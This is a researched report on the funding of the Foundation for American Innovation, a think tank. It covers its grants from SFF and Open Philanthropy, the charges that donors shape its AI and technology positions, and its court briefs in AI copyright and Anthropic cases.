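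The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommenders would have given FAI more with a larger budget. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF simulated larger budgets to suggest grants that other donors could make. An extra $5 million for the whole round would have brought FAI another $80,000, and an extra $15 million would have brought it $230,000.

### How much of FAI's income this represents

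The four awards dated 2023 and 2024 came from two funders and total $1.683 million, equal to about 19% of the roughly $8.65 million in contributions FAI reported for those years. The total is also more than four times what FAI paid Hammond in salary over the same period, so it could have supported a small team.

The share was much lower in 2025, when SFF's $777,000 equaled about 4% of FAI's revenue of roughly $20 million. Revenue had grown much faster than SFF's awards. FAI hasn't reported its 2026 revenue, so the latest award's share can't be calculated yet.

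The 19% is a rough estimate, partly because of timing. SFF pays after it announces its recommendations, and its 2024 round was in the second half of the year. FAI received an early speculation grant of $25,000 from that round, leaving $493,000 to be paid. If FAI booked the rest in 2025, the share for 2023 and 2024 falls to about 14%.

Some evidence suggests that the money arrived in 2024. FAI's largest grant that year, which Impala puts at more than $493,000, is so close in size to SFF's remainder that the two are probably the same grant, paid through an intermediary. If so, counting it only once brings FAI's identified grants for 2024 to $1.36 million, or 26% of revenue.

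SFF warns that Tallinn may not complete some recommended grants if they prove too difficult or slow to arrange. FAI lists SFF among its supporters, so at least some of the money must have arrived, but SFF's list isn't proof that each grant was paid.

The largest uncertainty is how FAI spent the money. Only the two Open Philanthropy grants, $976,000 or 28% of the $3.5 million, had AI policy as their stated purpose, and the second of those was for operations. SFF probably backed FAI for its AI work too. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, about $29 million of the $34.33 million that SFF allocated that year went to AI. But all four SFF awards were general support, so FAI may have spent them on energy policy or rent.

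FAI could also have used general support from other donors, such as the Hewlett Foundation, to pay for AI research. The 19% is these two funders' share of FAI's income, not their share of the AI programme's budget, which could be much higher.

Open Philanthropy and SFF may also look more dominant than they are, because they publish their awards. They account for 69% of the identifiable grants for 2024, but only 18% of FAI's revenue that year. Some of the unidentified donors may also have paid for work on AI.

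## Do donors shape its positions on technology?

No public document shows a donor changing a position that FAI or its staff already held. FAI's court briefs have favoured AI companies that it lists as supporters, and its chief AI writer shares some concerns with the philanthropists who fund work on AI risk. Donors may have shaped those views or chosen to fund people who already held them.

### The two charges

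The "abundance" movement aims to make it easier to build homes, power plants and new technology. Critics on the left argue that wealthy people with technology and energy interests have adopted it as cover for deregulation. In the Revolving Door Project's *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), a press release for a longer report, researcher Henry Burke complained that most abundance supporters are happy to appear alongside groups that take money from "big tech figures, oil barons, and committed Trump supporters". The release doesn't name FAI, but FAI fits much of the description. It takes money from technology and oil companies, and it told a federal appeals court that its mission was to support a "more abundant future" (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025).

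Other critics on this side name FAI's funders. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a small group of AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The group includes OpenAI, Anthropic and the founders of the venture capital firm a16z. FAI lists all three organisations as supporters. The $180 million is good evidence that these donors want to shape AI policy, but it went to election groups, not think tanks.

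The Tech Transparency Project made an earlier version of the charge in December 2019, in *Google and the Koch Network*. The report identified at least 32 policy groups and universities that had received money from both Google and the Koch network since 2010, and argued that the groups were protecting Google from regulation. Its published summary doesn't mention the Lincoln Network, though Google and the Charles Koch Foundation had both given money to that group.

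The opposite charge comes from the Trump administration and its allies. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires in the effective altruism movement. Sacks cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on AI risk to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, who have both paid for awards to FAI. The article doesn't mention FAI.

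Roytburg's evidence that the grants had an effect was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Countries can differ on AI for many reasons, so the poll can't show that grants caused the gap. Open Philanthropy told him that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both the risks and the benefits.

Sacks also has a stake. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns for lighter AI rules, are senior executives at Sacks's investment firm. That doesn't make him wrong about the donors, but anyone who dismisses FAI because of its donors would have to dismiss Innovation Council Action too.

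Sacks has allies on the populist right. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* accuses an overlapping set of donors of building "captive think tanks" and front groups, and cites the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, but not FAI, as examples. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, does name FAI in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article about left-leaning money behind "election safeguards" for AI. Under the heading "Balance on the Right", the article notes that FAI has funders on both the right and the left, but it does not accuse them of controlling FAI.

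Both charges therefore rest mostly on association. The first involves more known money, since companies and venture capital firms gave FAI about eight times as much in 2025 as SFF recommended for it that year. The balance could be very different for the AI programme, whose budget FAI doesn't publish.

### FAI's answers

FAI's oldest answer is from 2019, when the Lincoln Network wrote that it was "very careful not to allow donors to predetermine or unduly influence" its work. It said it typically started work on a subject before seeking money dedicated to it. If FAI still does this, a grant can't be the reason a project exists, though it can still affect the project's conclusions. The statement also doesn't address general support, which is what all four of SFF's awards were for. At the time, companies supplied less than a tenth of the Lincoln Network's money.

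The Foundation for American Innovation also has what it calls an open voice policy. Staff may endorse positions, talk to the media and openly disagree with one another, and FAI generally takes no position as an institution. This makes it harder for a donor to buy an official position. But staff have this freedom only while they remain "consistent with FAI's work, values, and mission", and the policy doesn't specify who judges that. The policy also doesn't cover hiring, and a think tank can let its staff write what they like while still hiring people whose views will appeal to donors.

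FAI bans gifts from foreign governments and adversaries, but the ban doesn't cover American companies with a stake in a policy. OpenAI can donate while FAI's lawyers file briefs on AI and copyright, and ExxonMobil can donate while FAI's staff write about energy permits. FAI's published policies don't cap the share of income that may come from one donor, or require writers to disclose when a company that would benefit from their argument also funds FAI.

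### Influence and selection

Critics who say donors influence a think tank usually mean that their money changes what it argues. Donors can also fund people who already agree with them. This changes nobody's mind at the think tank, but it can still change the public debate, because people with funding can hire more staff and meet more officials than equally sincere people without it.

There is direct evidence that funders of AI safety work look for groups that suit their aims. In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, lukeprog, a grantmaker in the field, encouraged readers to "start or expand a right-of-center policy group" that would work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and to apply for funding. The grantmaker wrote that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but that years of searching had turned up only a few opportunities that looked good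 enough. Such a funder would be glad to find a group like FAI.

But donors' choices about whom to fund can also influence the positions groups take. Anyone on the right who read that post learned which worries would attract money, and could adjust their work without a donor asking. Such influence would leave almost no trace in public documents.

Outsiders can check timing most easily. If money changed FAI's views, the views should shift after a grant arrives and perhaps shift back after it ends. If donors chose FAI for its views, FAI should have held them before the grant and kept them after it ended. It would also help to know whether FAI publishes work that hurts a sponsor, and whether that sponsor keeps giving. Better evidence, such as grant agreements, drafts changed after a donor saw them, or projects FAI dropped, would have to come from FAI or its donors.

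The Foundation for American Innovation may provide audited financial statements on request, which might help answer this question. Such statements sometimes show that a few donors supplied much of a year's income, usually without naming them.

### Nvidia and chip exports

In September 2025, FAI posted the opening of an article that called Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, potentially one of the greatest threats to American security. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten attributes the argument to David Cowan, an FAI fellow.

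The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nvidia Is a National Security Risk* (2025) accuses Nvidia of getting around the 2022 and 2023 export restrictions, partly by selling less advanced chips to China. It also argues that smugglers move restricted chips there through Singapore, where Nvidia's revenue rose from $2.3 billion in 2023 to $23.7 billion in 2025. Revenue alone doesn't show where the chips ended up, though the article adds that Singapore has opened investigations into smuggling. The full version, published in Compact under the same title, quotes Hammond on Nvidia's lack of "corporate patriotic responsibility". So at least two people at FAI were willing to attack the company in public.

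A think tank that simply served the technology industry would have had good reason to leave Nvidia, the industry's most valuable company, alone. Publishing work that goes against Nvidia's interests may also be risky. Alexander quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who reported "widespread fear" among think tank researchers who do such work.

But Nvidia isn't on FAI's list of supporters, so the article offended no known donor, and it may have suited some. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese developers that export controls are meant to slow, and many funders of AI safety work favour tight control of advanced chips. Plenty of conservatives also want the controls because they distrust China, regardless of funding. The article therefore counts against the broadest form of the left's charge, that FAI serves technology companies in general, but does little to test Sacks's charge.

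### Competition among the sponsors

Competition policy divides FAI's supporters. Alphabet owns Google, which runs the dominant search engine and one of the two dominant app stores. DuckDuckGo and Mozilla compete with Google's products and distribute their apps through its store. Proton, whose main shareholder is on FAI's list of philanthropic supporters, does the same. A law that forced app stores to open up would probably cost Alphabet money and help the other three. Apple, which runs the other big store, is not on the list.

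Taking either side on app stores would help some FAI sponsors and hurt others, so a match between a writer's position and a sponsor's interest would prove very little. To detect influence, an outsider would need to know how much each company gave and when, then check whether FAI's output moved towards the interests of the bigger or newer donors. FAI doesn't publish the amounts or dates.

In 2019, FAI, then called the Lincoln Network, worried that money from Google and Facebook would look like a conflict of interest. Its current policies don't include a similar warning.

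### Frontier Legal Defense and the court briefs

Court briefs are a better test of donor influence than articles, because FAI files them in its own name. Its general counsel, Tim Hwang, files them on FAI's behalf as a "friend of the court", an outsider who offers a judge arguments in someone else's case.

One 2025 brief concerned a copyright suit by authors against Anthropic. The trial judge had allowed the case to proceed on behalf of a class covering up to seven million books. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) called this the largest copyright class action in history and argued that such cases would burden young companies with overwhelming damages and scare off their investors. Anthropic, which stood to gain most directly, is on FAI's current list of supporters.

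In September 2025 FAI supported Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used headnotes, the editorial summaries of court rulings written by a Thomson Reuters service, to train a legal search tool. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) sets out the argument:

1. Ross copied the headnotes only as a private, intermediate step, and its users saw court opinions and never the headnotes.
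2. Such copying favours fair use, the legal exception that permits some copying without permission, if it serves a different purpose from the original and takes no more than is reasonably necessary.
3. When judges assess the harm to the copyright owner, they should count only lost sales or licences of the protected text. They should not count lost fees for permission to train an AI on it.

The third step probably helps AI companies the most, because copyright owners often argue that unlicensed training deprives them of licensing fees. Ross is not on FAI's list of supporters, but FAI pointed out that nearly all AI models go through the same kind of training, so the ruling would matter for them too. Some of FAI's sponsors might dislike one limit in its rule, which would not protect a company whose product stores the copied prose or shows it to users.

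Both 2025 briefs say in a footnote that nobody apart from FAI and its counsel gave money intended to pay for the brief. The footnote doesn't rule out company donations to FAI's general budget, which may cover Hwang's salary.

FAI took Anthropic's side again in March 2026. The Department of War had excluded the company from some government supply chains as a security risk, and Anthropic asked a court to suspend the order. In FAI's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Hwang argued that Congress had required specific steps before such an order, including a finding that less intrusive measures would not work. Hwang said the available record didn't show that the department had taken those steps, but also urged the judges to preserve the department's lawful power to exclude risky suppliers.

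This brief set FAI against an administration in which FAI's former director Michael Kratsios holds a senior post. A think tank that cared only about access to the White House would probably have stayed out. The brief can't show whether FAI acted from principle or from loyalty to a sponsor, because either motive would have put it on the same side. The D.C. Circuit's April 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers alongside FAI's.

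In October 2026, FAI posted another brief, in the copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, both listed among its supporters. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the judge had accepted 56 friend-of-the-court briefs. The American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were among those backing the two companies. So a group can favour a broad reading of fair use without being an AI company or investing in one.

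Between the March and October briefs, FAI made this work a formal programme. Its announcement, *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026), describes a rapid-response legal team, under Hwang, that will oppose concentrations of power, "incumbent rent-seeking" and government overreach in AI. Neither the announcement nor the programme's page, *Frontier Legal Defense*, names a funder. Both appeal for litigators and "the resources to back them".

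Hwang had filed at least three briefs before the June 2026 appeal, which fits FAI's claim that it starts work before seeking dedicated money. His career could also explain his views without donor influence. He was general counsel of the AI developer Inflection AI and led Google's public policy work on AI, so he may well have held these views before he joined FAI.

The date when Anthropic began to support FAI is an important missing fact. If its first gift came after the 2025 brief, the brief can't have been a response to the money, though the gift might have been a reward for the brief. The programme's stated opposition to "incumbent rent-seeking" could eventually bring it into conflict with one of FAI's larger sponsors. A brief against a large sponsor would be stronger evidence of independence than any of FAI's written policies.

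### Before, during and after Open Philanthropy's support

FAI's AI programme began in April 2023, two months before Open Philanthropy's first grant. In May, Hammond, FAI's main writer on AI, published *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, a Politico essay that called for a large government effort to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. This timing is consistent with Open Philanthropy choosing FAI because it already held such views. But the essay appeared only a month before the grant, and funders often talk to applicants for longer than that before they announce a grant.

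In May 2024, while the support lasted, Hammond published *Ninety-five Theses on AI* on his own blog. He argued that government oversight of the leading AI companies was prudent, but that most proposed AI regulations were premature or badly designed. A funder worried about catastrophe would welcome his case for oversight, and many technology investors would welcome his criticism of the proposed regulations.

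Open Philanthropy made its exit grant two months later. FAI's concern about advanced AI hasn't faded since, which suggests that Open Philanthropy's money wasn't sustaining it. In November 2026 Hammond described the arrival of super intelligence as "exciting, dangerous, and truly uncharted territory" and its governance as perhaps the most important policy question of the time. He warned about cyberattacks and compromised AI agents, but he was also enthusiastic about scientific discovery and manufacturing in orbit, and he did not call for a pause in AI development. His warning about putting untested agents on government systems is awkward for AI companies that sell to the government, several of which support FAI.

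The comparison is only modest evidence for selection. The technology itself changed a great deal over those three years, and Hammond says he renamed the programme because of its progress. Donors worried about AI risk also kept funding FAI after Open Philanthropy left. SFF's awards to FAI grew every year from 2023 to 2026, and Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for Open Philanthropy's exit grant, supplied most of the latest award.
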